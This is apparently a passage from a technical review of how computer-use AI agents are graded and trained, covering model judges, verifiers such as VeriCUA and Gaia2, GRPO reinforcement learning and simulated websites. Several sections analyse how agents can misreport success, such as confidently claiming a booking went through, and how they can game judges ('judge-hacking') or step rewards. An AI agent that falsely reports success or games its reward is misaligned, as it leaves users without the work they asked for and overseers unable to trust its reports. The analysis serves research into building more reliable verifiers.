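A basic judge receives the task, some screenshots and the agent's text, and returns "success" or "failure". In the standard setup that Sun and colleagues use, it gets the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and action at every step. For the Lisbon booking, the last five screenshots would probably include the confirmation page but not the full list of results, so the judge would have to rely on the agent's text to decide whether the flat was the cheapest.

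False claims of success are hard for a model judge to catch. If an agent takes fourteen sensible steps, then mistakes a summary page for a confirmation and confidently reports success, a database check will fail the attempt, but a judge reading the steps and the report may pass it.

Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens. They collected 1,019 attempts by agents from four model families on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. About 43 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The researchers then had 27 vision-language models, which read both images and text, judge the same attempts.

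The most accurate judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels 89.7 per cent of the time. Across all the models, two-thirds of the errors were unfinished tasks that the judge accepted. Judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes, and the strongest judges about twice as often.

Sun and colleagues then varied what the judges were shown. Using three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7 per cent of the verdicts. So the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account, which is least trustworthy when the agent has misunderstood what happened.

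The researchers also assembled a harder set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70 per cent of these were failures, so Opus 4.8's score of 69.7 per cent was no better than that of a judge that always answered "failure". Judges err less often on ordinary attempts. But an agent in training may produce more and more attempts that are hard to judge, because it earns a reward when the judge mistakes a failure for a success.

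Running a judge again or adding more judges helps little. A judge with some randomness in its output changes 6 to 9 per cent of its verdicts when rerun on identical input. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point better than the best judge alone, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool was right for 99 per cent of attempts, but any pool with one very lenient and one very strict judge would nearly always contain the right verdict.

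Accurate judges are also expensive. Judging the full set with Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or roughly 10 cents per attempt. At that price, judging the 64,000 attempts in one pass through 1,000 tasks would cost about $6,300. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two cheaper judges, called OS-Shepherd, on trajectories that several strong judges had graded almost unanimously. The larger one scored 85.6 per cent on the full set and 62.7 per cent on the hard set. The training labels may still contain errors that all the strong judges shared.

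### What small error rates do to training

A judge with 90 per cent accuracy can give half its rewards to failed attempts. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of the 100 successes and 10 per cent of the 900 failures, it rewards 90 of each.

In general, if the true success rate is $p$, and the judge accepts a share $s$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, the share of rewarded attempts that are failures is

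$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Among attempts the judge marks as successful, the share that actually failed is 10 per cent when the agent succeeds half the time, but 84 per cent with the same judge when the agent succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning can start at success rates this low, where the judge's errors do the most harm.

Real judges are close to this example. In OSReward, Opus 4.8 accepted 91.1 per cent of successful attempts and 11.1 per cent of failed ones. If 10 per cent of attempts truly succeeded, about 52 per cent of those it rewarded would be failures. GPT-4o accepted 31 per cent of failed attempts, which would raise that share to 74 per cent.

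Accepting failures matters much more here than rejecting successes. If the judge in the example accepted only 1 per cent of failures, the share of failures among rewarded attempts would fall from 50 to 9 per cent. If it instead accepted every success, the share would fall only to 47 per cent.

The harm also depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it accepts them at random, a success still earns a reward nine times as often as a failure, so the reward for reinforcement learning is noisy but still favors success. If it mostly accepts failures that end in a confident claim, training rewards confident claims. Imitation learning suffers in both cases, because half the recordings it copies are failures.

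### Reading the whole attempt

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier. It works in five main steps:

1. A model writes a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, from the task alone. When one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, it tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
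2. A model rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones. Evidence from the middle of a long attempt can therefore reach the final judgment.
3. The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may reveal a claim that the agent made up, and the screenshots take precedence.
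4. It looks for side effects, such as an item the agent added to a cart when the user only wanted to compare prices.
5. It gives separate verdicts on process and outcome.

The process score measures how well the agent worked under the circumstances. It is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If the lodging site requires a login the agent doesn't have, the agent can get full marks for process, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no flat. A single score would either penalize the agent for the missing login or count the failed booking as a success.

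The criteria are also independent, so the verifier deducts points for each mistake only once. An agent that misreads a price and picks the wrong flat loses points for the choice, but not for then booking that flat.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on attempts by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. They had people label 140 attempts from WebTailBench and 106 from Online-Mind2Web. The last column below applies the formula above to their results:

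| Judge | Test set | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among rewarded attempts if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | WebTailBench | 76% | 45% | 84% |
| WebJudge | WebTailBench | 67% | 22% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier | WebTailBench | 68% | 1% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | 88% | 60% | 86% |
| WebJudge | Online-Mind2Web | 88% | 40% | 80% |
| Universal Verifier | Online-Mind2Web | 69% | 8% | 51% |

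The Universal Verifier accepts far fewer failures, but it also rejects almost a third of the successes. It accepts 8 per cent of failures on Online-Mind2Web, and at that rate half the rewards on hard tasks would still go to failures. Its 1 per cent rate on WebTailBench is also uncertain, because the published accuracy implies that the set contained only about 60 failures. Judging one of them differently would change the rate by nearly two points.

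Part of the improvement comes from a newer model. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebVoyager the same model as their own verifier, GPT-5.2, the share of failures it accepted on WebTailBench fell from 45 to 10 per cent. But WebVoyager then missed 44 per cent of the successes, so their verifier still has a clear advantage. Their verifier needs more computation, though, and made more than 60 model calls to judge an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

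The human labels are also uncertain. On Online-Mind2Web, people judged the attempts on their own, then saw the verifier's reasoning and changed 34 outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. People can also give too much credit to an attempt that looks methodical. In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and the annotator trusted the result until the verifier pointed out a cheaper car in the list.

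The annotators may sometimes have deferred to the verifier when they should not have. The verifier rejected 62 per cent of the attempts they judged successful before seeing its reasoning, and 35 per cent of those they judged successful afterwards.

### Inspecting the software afterwards

A judge that sees only the record of an attempt may not be able to tell whether it succeeded. If the last screenshot of the Lisbon attempt shows "Processing", the judge can't tell whether the booking went through, but opening the account's list of bookings would show it. A verification agent makes this kind of check by operating the software after the attempt. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one called VAGEN, which reads the trajectory and can then interact with the environment.

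The judging agent has to decide what to check and when to stop. *VeriCUA* (Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although finding one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the task had failed.

VeriCUA judges success with two models. The first, the Judge, reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The agent fails if any check is violated and succeeds if all are satisfied. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the second model, the Probe, which looks for evidence in the software. The Probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps each, and its instructions forbid it to repair the agent's work.

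The researchers train only the Judge. It receives 1 point for a correct verdict without the Probe and 0.7 with it. It loses 0.7 points for a wrong verdict without the Probe and 0.3 with it, and loses 1 point if it fails to reach a verdict. Suppose the Judge is right with probability $q$ from the record alone and with probability 0.9 after using the Probe. Its expected reward is $1.7q - 0.7$ without the Probe and 0.6 with it, so using the Probe gives a higher expected reward if $q$ is below about 0.76.

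When training an ordinary agent, developers can reset a task and compare many attempts from the same start. This is difficult with a verification agent because the Judge starts from wherever the agent being judged left the software. Repeating that agent's actions may not recreate the same state, and the Probe's actions alter it. VeriCUA therefore makes one verification attempt per final state and compares rewards across different states.

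Zhizhou Wang and colleagues trained the Judge on OSWorld and tested it on OSWorld, the phone benchmark MobileWorld, and WebArena-Verified. The figures below show how often each verifier agreed with the benchmark's code checks:

| Verifier | OSWorld (414 attempts) | MobileWorld (100) | WebArena-Verified (100) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |
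| VeriCUA's small model, before training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| VeriCUA, after training | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Training improved the Judge most on OSWorld, where it had been trained. On WebArena-Verified, its accuracy rose by just over one percentage point, to 62.8 per cent, which is poor for a yes-or-no question.

The researchers then used VeriCUA's verdicts as the reward for training another agent on 206 single-application tasks from OSWorld. They tested it on those tasks and on 74 held-out tasks that required several applications, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in four attempts. The share of solved tasks rose from 43.93 to 47.14 per cent overall, and from 17.57 to 22.97 per cent on the multi-application tasks.

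These gains over the agent before any training amount to nine of the 280 tasks overall and four of the 74 multi-application tasks. An agent trained with verdicts from the untrained Judge also improved. VeriCUA scored 1.43 points higher than that agent overall (four tasks) and 2.70 points higher on the multi-application tasks (two tasks).

Differences this small could be due to chance. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports that results varied widely across repeated training runs of a computer-use agent. It estimates that, if results vary as much in other experiments, a single-run improvement of typical published size would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. The VeriCUA comparison appears to use one training run for each kind of reward.

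According to the training logs, the Judge called on the Probe in only about 4 per cent of its decisions, so nearly all the rewards depended on the agent's record. The verdicts agreed with OSWorld's checks 81.4 per cent of the time. VeriCUA missed only 4.6 per cent of successes, so most of its errors must have been failures that it accepted.

A reward model makes errors, so developers need a separate way to measure the trained agent. Sahu and Pandey used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose the training situations, supply the correct actions and define correct responses in the test. By this measure, their trained agent stopped after finishing an order in 97 per cent of test situations. They acknowledge that such figures show only whether training can give an agent the verifier's judgment. For independent evidence, they graded whole tasks by reading the database of a LinkedIn replica,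 where success rose from none of 15 attempts to eight of 20.

### Asking the model a narrower question

If developers can see what the agent changed, they can grade mostly with code and use a model only for the rest. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated phone with twelve apps. The agent acts through commands instead of clicks, so the system records exactly what it did. The verifier ignores actions that only read information and compares the ones that change something against a reference. Code compares fixed values such as identifiers, and a model compares flexible text.

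Suppose the user asks the agent to book the Lisbon flat and tell the host they will arrive after 10 p.m. Code can check the flat, dates and number of guests. The model receives only the message and the reference, and decides whether the message gives the right arrival time.

This is much easier than judging fifty screenshots, where the model has to find the few that matter, read small text in them and work out what the correct result would have been. It also sees the agent's claim to have succeeded. Here, the model is given the change as evidence and the reference as the correct answer, and it does not see the agent's account of its own work. The model in Echoverse that compares database changes with a reference has a similarly narrow task.

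Froger and colleagues tested their verifier on 450 attempts that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels 98 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model judge working alone. Of the attempts it accepted, 99 per cent were real successes, compared with 53 per cent for the judge. The model inside the verifier was Llama 3.3 70B, which completed only 4.4 per cent of Gaia2's tasks as an agent. A model can therefore be good enough to compare a message with a reference even if it can rarely do the whole task.

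The method needs a record of the changes and a reference outcome, so it can't replace a full judge when the site's database is hidden or the request has no settled answer. Hu and colleagues expect the conflict between reliable and scalable rewards to lead developers to combine several kinds of check.

The model still reads some text that the agent wrote. Froger and colleagues encountered "judge-hacking", or reward hacking aimed at the model judge. Their verifier includes checks against this when it compares an agent's actions with the reference.

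## Turning graded attempts into a trained agent

Echoverse, CUA-Gym and ComputerRL use versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train agents on graded attempts. GRPO compares each attempt's grade with the grades of other attempts at the same task.

### One training step

Suppose the agent attempts the Lisbon booking eight times from the same starting data and succeeds three times. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the group's average is 3/8, or 0.375. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus this average:

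$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375.

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning of Computer-Use Agents for Environment Adaptation*, do:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

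The standard deviation in the example is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$, so the advantages become about +1.29 and −0.77.

The model writes each action as a string of tokens (words or parts of words), and it gives every possible next token a probability. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, training maximizes a limited quantity:

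$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The ratio $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the agent chose the correct departure date with a probability of 30 per cent, raising that probability above 36 per cent brings no further gain in that training step.

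Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and use its prediction in place of the group average. Pandya and colleagues chose the group comparison partly to avoid training such a network on long sequences of screenshots.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The group then doesn't change the weights, although its attempts used as much computing time as any others.

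Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. It doubles a success's advantage from 0.5 to 1 when four of eight attempts succeed, but triples it from 0.875 to 2.65 when only one does. If a verifier wrongly marked that one attempt as a success, the division triples the effect of the error. Pandya and colleagues leave the division out because nearly unanimous groups come mostly from the easiest tasks and the hopeless ones. Wang and colleagues include it in their main formula for CUA-Gym, but they report in their training details that they switched it off because it amplifies noise.

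### Choosing tasks the agent sometimes solves

A group is useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$, eight independent attempts give a mixed group with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. The middle column of this table shows the result:

| How often the agent solves the task | Chance of a mixed group in eight attempts | Chance that Echoverse's filter keeps the task |
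|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 34% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | 75% |
| 50% | 99% | 88% |

Amazon AGI Lab recommends training mainly on tasks that the agent solves roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Its system tracks recent success rates and changes the task selection as the agent improves. The table supports this advice, since nearly every group of attempts in that range includes both successes and failures, but Amazon does not report how much the selection improves training.

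Echoverse selects its tasks once, before reinforcement learning begins. Pandya and colleagues ran the starting model four times on every candidate task and kept the tasks it solved one, two or three times. This test is coarse, as the last column of the table shows. A task with a 10 per cent success rate is kept about a third of the time, while an ideal task with a 50 per cent rate is rejected one time in eight. The test also measures only the starting model, so during training some chosen tasks may become too easy and some rejected as too hard may become solvable.

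The final pool had 353 tasks from five applications, and 189 of them were labeled "hard". Two applications had only 41 and 35 suitable tasks, so the researchers repeated some of these to give each application at least 60 entries in the training set.

Xue and colleagues generate new tasks as the agent improves. After each round of training, the agent attempts the current tasks several times, and a language model uses the success rates to write the next set. The model adds requirements to tasks the agent usually solves, moves those it sometimes solves to new situations, and splits those it rarely solves into smaller tasks. An agent that almost never completes the Lisbon booking might, for example, first practise setting dates in the calendar. People who checked 144 of the generated tasks found 94 per cent meaningful and possible to carry out.

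### Crediting single actions

The basic method gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so one wrong date counts against all fourteen actions in a failed booking, and opening a useless menu gets credit if the booking succeeds.

Comparing several attempts corrects part of this. In the group with three successes, every attempt opens the search box. The three successes push that action up by 0.625 each and the five failures push it down by 0.375 each, so the total push is zero. A wrong date that appears only in two failures gets a total of −0.75. Training can therefore pick out the bad action without anyone labelling it.

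In a small group, chance can distort the comparison. Suppose the agent opens the useless menu in two of the successes and one of the failures. The net effect is $2 \times 0.625 - 0.375 = +0.875$, so this training step encourages opening the menu more strongly than it discourages choosing the wrong date. More groups would average this out, but long attempts contain many more such coincidences, and each attempt still has only one verdict.

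Length causes another problem, because failed attempts often last longer than successful ones. Suppose each success takes 14 actions and each failure takes 50. Summed over all actions, the upward push is $3 \times 14 \times 0.625 \approx 26$ and the downward push is $5 \times 50 \times 0.375 \approx 94$. Most of the update would go into discouraging whatever the agent did in failed attempts, including many reasonable clicks. Xue and colleagues prevent this by first averaging over the actions within each attempt, so that a long attempt counts no more than a short one.

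In ComputerRL, Lai and colleagues instead take the group average over actions. Each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, and every other action gets 0. In the example, 42 of the 292 actions earn a reward, so the average falls to 0.14. Each unrewarded action then has an advantage of only −0.14 before division by the standard deviation, and the total upward and downward pushes are equal.

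Neither correction identifies which action caused a failure. Amazon AGI Lab warns that penalizing every action in a failed attempt can damage useful skills, such as finding the right page before making a mistake. It suggests giving partial credit for milestones that the verifier can detect.

### Echoverse's two rewards

Pandya and colleagues address the problem by grading each action as well as the whole attempt. They add two rewards:

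$$R_{\text{action}} = R_{\text{attempt}} + \lambda R_{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

The first comes from the database check. The second is 1 or 0 and comes from a model judge, GPT-4.1, which looks at the screenshot taken before the action, with the click target marked. An action earns 1 if it visibly took effect and the next action builds on it. It earns 0 if it repeats an earlier action, changes nothing, causes an error or scrolls aimlessly. The judge is instructed to compare consecutive screenshots and ignore the agent's own account.

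The advantage is each action's total reward minus the average over every action in all eight attempts. Suppose three attempts succeed, all have the same length, and 80 per cent of the actions in each take effect. The average is then $0.375 + 0.8 = 1.175$, and the advantages are:

| Action | In a successful attempt | In a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | +0.825 | −0.175 |
| Wasted | −0.175 | −1.175 |

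Training still discourages a useful click in a failed attempt, but much less than a wasted one.

Three rules are meant to give the database verdict priority over the step reward. If the outcome is wrong, the last action gets no step reward, so the agent can't earn credit by guessing when to stop. An agent that declares itself finished with the wrong outcome also receives a penalty of 0.1. The step reward applies only during training, and the test score uses the database verdict alone.

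These rules protect the end of the attempt and the test, but in the middle of an attempt the judge's assessment counts as much as the database result. A wasted click in a successful booking and a useful click in a failed one both earn a total of 1. An agent could also collect step rewards by opening irrelevant flats, as long as each click visibly worked and the next one followed from it.

The step reward also changes what the agent can learn from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Pandya and colleagues discard tasks that the starting model never solves because, they argue, every advantage would be zero. Under their formula, that is true only of advantages from the attempt reward. If all eight attempts fail and 80 per cent of the actions take effect, the actions that take effect have an advantage of +0.2 and the rest have −0.8. The agent would learn which clicks take effect,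 but not which of them lead to a booking.

The researchers trained their 9-billion-parameter model on 16 tasks per step with eight attempts at each, or 128 attempts in total. They tested it on 125 held-out tasks, 25 from each of the five applications. After 50 steps, its score had risen from 58.8 to 68.0 per cent, a gain equivalent to 11 or 12 tasks.

The score on a test of 125 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points at this level, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Pandya and colleagues also report only one run, with no comparison run that omits the step reward, so it is unclear how much each reward contributed.

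Repeated training runs can produce widely different results. Sahu and Pandey trained an agent five times to click a "Remote" filter on a replica of a job site. In held-out situations that called for the click, the five versions clicked the filter 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 per cent of the time. The training in their experiment repaired single mistakes, so other kinds of training may vary less.

### Fitting long screenshot histories into training

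Screenshots take up much of a model's context window. In CUA-Gym, a 100-step attempt can reach about 200,000 tokens, but the training limit is 144,000. Cutting the attempt to fit would remove either the final steps, which often decide whether it succeeds, or the early steps, which contain the reasons for later actions.

Wang and colleagues instead make several training examples from one attempt. After every ten steps, they create another example that replaces the older screenshots with a short placeholder but keeps the recent screenshots and the agent's text from the older steps. An example made near the end of the Lisbon booking would show the confirmation page in full but keep only the agent's written action from the search page. Training changes the probabilities of only the agent's recent output, because the environment supplied the screenshots.

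The method needs no second model to summarize the history, but a placeholder keeps no details. If the agent saw a price on an early screenshot and didn't write it down, later examples no longer contain it. Every example gets the full reward of its attempt, and long attempts yield more examples than short ones, which may give long attempts extra weight. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging.

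### When generation and training software disagree

Large training systems usually generate attempts with one program and update the model's weights with another. CUA-Gym generates attempts with SGLang and updates the weights with verl. Even with identical weights, the two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, for example because they round numbers differently.

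The differences matter because they multiply over an attempt. Suppose an attempt has 50 actions of 100 tokens each, and the training program gives each token a probability 0.1 per cent higher than the generating program did. Over 5,000 tokens, the two programs' probabilities for the whole attempt differ by a factor of $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, but a consistent error makes training update the model as if it had behaved differently.

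Amazon AGI Lab lists three remedies. The first is to use the same numerical precision in the training and generating programs. The second is importance sampling, which multiplies each part of the update by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. A token with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8. The third is to cap these weights, because a few very large ones can make training unstable, though the cap adds a small bias. Echoverse corrects each token separately and caps the weight at 2.

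Wang and colleagues use a variant of GRPO called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). It calculates one ratio for a whole sequence and takes its root according to length:

$$\rho = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\right)^{1/|\tau|}$$

Here $\pi(\tau)$ is the model's probability of producing the sequence $\tau$, and $|\tau|$ is the sequence's length. For the 5,000 tokens above, taking the root brings the factor of 148 back to 1.001. The ratio also has to account for real changes in the model, because CUA-Gym's generating program may use weights that are up to four updates old.

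### What imitation and reinforcement learning each added

All three projects trained the agent on successful recordings before reinforcement learning, so a comparison between the original and final models combines two effects. Some of the published results separate them:

| System and model | Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | 14 sets of tasks | 36.5% | 67.1% | – |
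| Echoverse, Qwen3.5-9B | 125 held-out tasks | – | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | about 53% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | – | 72.6% |
| ComputerRL, Qwen2.5-14B | OSWorld | 15.2% | 31.9% | 45.8% |

Imitation provided most of Echoverse's improvement. Pandya and colleagues trained the model on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, which raised its average over 14 sets of tasks by 30.6 points. On the five applications they later used for reinforcement learning, the average rose from 34.0 to 63.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning then added 9.2 points, measured on a different selection of tasks from the same five applications.

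By contrast, the smaller CUA-Gym model's gain on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, came from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, after which it scored about 53 per cent, slightly below the original model's score. The larger model's gain of 10.4 points combines the effects of both training stages. Its final score of 72.6 per cent is almost the same as the 72.9 per cent scored by Sonnet, the model it had imitated.

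The difference probably depends on how much the models could already do. Echoverse's starting model solved about a third of its tasks, so it had much to learn from a stronger model's recordings. CUA-Gym's smaller model solved more than half of its benchmark before this training and received far fewer recordings.

Wang and colleagues used 10,858 tasks for reinforcement learning, with 128 tasks in each step and 16 attempts at each task. A full run of 1,000 steps would produce about two million attempts, compared with 6,400 in Echoverse's 50 steps. The attempts ran on a pool of 2,000 virtual machines. A run took about five days, using 192 graphics processors for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one. In separate tests with the smaller model, training on 12,000 tasks reached a higher peak than training on 3,000 or 1,400. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the largest runs.

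Training also raised the smaller model's average from about one command per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, which made attempts 33 to 45 per cent shorter at the same level of performance. The larger model most often combined typing text with pressing a key, as in entering "Lisbon" and then pressing Enter. It still made about nine out of ten ordinary clicks as the only command in a step, probably because it needed to see their effect. The reward has no term for speed. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the step limit, since an attempt that runs out of steps usually earns less than one that finishes.

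ComputerRL separates the stages most clearly. Lai and colleagues recorded several models attempting tasks and kept more than 180,000 steps from successful attempts. For tasks that none of the models had solved, they picked a model at random to choose each action, which sometimes succeeded. Training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate the recordings raised its OSWorld score from 15.2 to 31.9 per cent, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0 per cent.

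Progress then stalled because the model's actions became too predictable. If eight attempts are almost identical, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the model learns little from the group. Lai and colleagues responded with Entropulse, a method that temporarily returns to imitation, using the agent's successful attempts from different points in the first round. The score slipped to 41.5 per cent, but the agent's actions became more varied, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8 per cent.

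The final ComputerRL agents used other models and scored 48.1 and 48.9 per cent on OSWorld, and 47.3 and 48.0 per cent on OSWorld-Verified. These agents could use programmatic calls as well as clicks, so their scores are not directly comparable with CUA-Gym's.

Imitation and reinforcement learning also correct different mistakes. Sahu and Pandey taught an agent to stop after an order. Before training, it never tried the "done" action in the situations they tested, so there was nothing for rewards to reinforce, and the agent had to learn the action by imitation. Pandya and colleagues report that their small model sometimes repeats a click on a control that doesn't respond. GPT-5.4 rarely makes this mistake, so its recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. During reinforcement learning, the small model encounters the mistake in its own attempts.

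### Tests on software the agent has trained on

Echoverse's 125 test tasks are new, but they use the same five applications and databases as the training tasks, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent could complete tasks on an unfamiliar site.

The same limit applies to the main results of CUA-Gym and ComputerRL. ComputerRL built its training environment on OSWorld, the benchmark it used for testing. CUA-Gym's training tasks cover 16 desktop applications. One of these, the spreadsheet LibreOffice Calc, is also in OSWorld and is one of the areas where the smaller model improved most.

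This limit matters less for desktop programs. LibreOffice is real software, so an agent trained on it can use the same menus in an office. EchoStay exists only for training and testing, so skill with its layout is useful only if it carries over to other sites.

Echoverse uses the same kind of database check for training and testing, so an agent that learned to exploit a weakness in the check could also score higher on the test. OSWorld's checks existed before Wang and colleagues generated CUA-Gym's reward programs, so a gain on OSWorld-Verified is less likely to come from faults in those programs.

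WebArena is a stricter test of CUA-Gym because none of its sites were among the training applications. The smaller model's score rose from 40.8 to 44.5 per cent and the larger one's from 54.0 to 56.0 per cent. If the researchers used all 812 tasks, these gains are about 30 and 16 tasks. Both gains are smaller than those on OSWorld-Verified, and the larger model's two-point gain could easily be chance. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how they check success, so unfamiliar software may explain only part of the difference in gains.

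## Fidelity and transfer to the live web

The fidelity of simulated sites, meaning how closely they resemble real ones, partly determines how much of an agent's training on them carries over to the live web. Separating several kinds of fidelity is useful because a simulated lodging site can have convincing photographs but a calendar that doesn't respond to clicks.

### Five kinds of fidelity

| Kind | On the Lisbon lodging site | What an agent may learn if it is missing |
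|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Pages look like those of real lodging sites | To recognize buttons in only one style |
| Behaviour of controls | The calendar refuses nights that are taken | To assume that every click worked |
| Coherent data | A new booking also appears in the host's calendar | To ignore what other pages say |
| Dependent workflows | The dates chosen first determine which flats are free later | To treat each step as separate |
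| Irregularities | Pop-ups, slow pages, redesigns, blocks on automated visitors | To expect the next page to load normally |

Pandya and colleagues require every Echoverse site to have working controls, coherent data and dependent workflows. They deliberately leave out most irregularities. The date is fixed and the data never change on their own, so a task means the same thing on every attempt.

Developers could put some irregularities back without losing this control. A random seed could decide which tasks get a cookie notice or a slow page, and all eight attempts in a group could share the seed to keep the comparison fair.

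To find out which kinds of fidelity matter, researchers would have to degrade one at a time and measure how agents then perform on live sites. The projects described here changed several things at once, so their results are only suggestive.

### Deep and shallow practice for two live sites

The closest thing to such a test is a comparison by Pandya and colleagues on Allrecipes, a recipe site, and Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets. They built a shallow simulated world for these two sites, with short, self-contained tasks, and a deep one, where an early action changed the options available later. They trained one copy of their 9-billion-parameter model on each world and tested both copies on the live sites, with tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that covers 15 real websites.

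| Model | Allrecipes | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| After shallow training | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| After deep training | 85.0% | 65.0% |

Pandya and colleagues think shallow training did harm because an agent can succeed in an easy world despite bad habits, such as taking unnecessary steps or repeating a click that does nothing. The agent's attempts on Hugging Face fit this explanation. With deep training, it ran out of steps on 9 of the 37 tasks, down from 15.

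The samples are small, however. On 37 tasks, a gain of 17 points is about six tasks, and if the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 11 points. Pandya and colleagues say only that each site had a few dozen tasks, but if Allrecipes had 40, the fall from 80 to 75 per cent would be two tasks. They read the result as evidence that training in a shallow world can be worse than no training, but not as a measure of how much depth helps. Even the evidence of harm is uncertain, because it rests on such a small difference on one site.

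The two sets of training data were also similar in size but not matched attempt by attempt. Longer tasks produce more actions per attempt, so the deep model may have had more to learn from. Training a third model on short tasks in the deep world would help separate the effect of the site from that of the tasks. If it did no better than the shallow model, the longer tasks would be the likely cause of the gain.

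The live tests mainly involved finding information on public pages, so data shared between users probably contributed little. Dependent workflows and realistic controls are the more likely explanations.

### One control in many forms

The two Echoverse collections of small sites each present one type of control, either date controls or search filters, in many designs. Pandya and colleagues trained agents on one collection or both, then tested them on the kinds of control used in training and on new kinds, such as a scroll wheel, a calendar heatmap and a picker for fiscal quarters. Some tasks required the agent to work out the date first, for example ten business days after a given start.

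| Test | Before | Dates only | Filters only | Both | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar date controls | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% | 89.8% |
| New date controls | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 94.7% |
| Familiar filters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| New filters | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the agents learned a rule instead of a layout. The scores on new controls partly support this, because an agent that had only memorized button positions would not have improved on a scroll wheel.

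But practice with filters raised the score on new date controls by 16.7 points, nearly as much as the 20 points from practice with dates, so most of that improvement did not require the date collection. One possible reason is that the filter collection includes a calendar for filtering by date, and some of the new filter panels ask for check-in and check-out dates. The agents may also have learned something more general, such as checking that a control has changed before moving on.

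Transfer to the new date controls was limited. An agent trained on both the date and filter collections still failed on over 40 per cent of these tasks, while GPT-5.4 failed on about 5 per cent. The main Echoverse model, which trained on these collections and ten full applications, scored 52.0 per cent, slightly less than the first agent.

Training on both collections raised the score on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on over 100 live websites, from 29.5 to 34.3 per cent. If the researchers ran all 300, that is about 14 more tasks completed.

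### Results on the live web

Three projects trained agents on simulated sites and tested them on live ones:

| Project and starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
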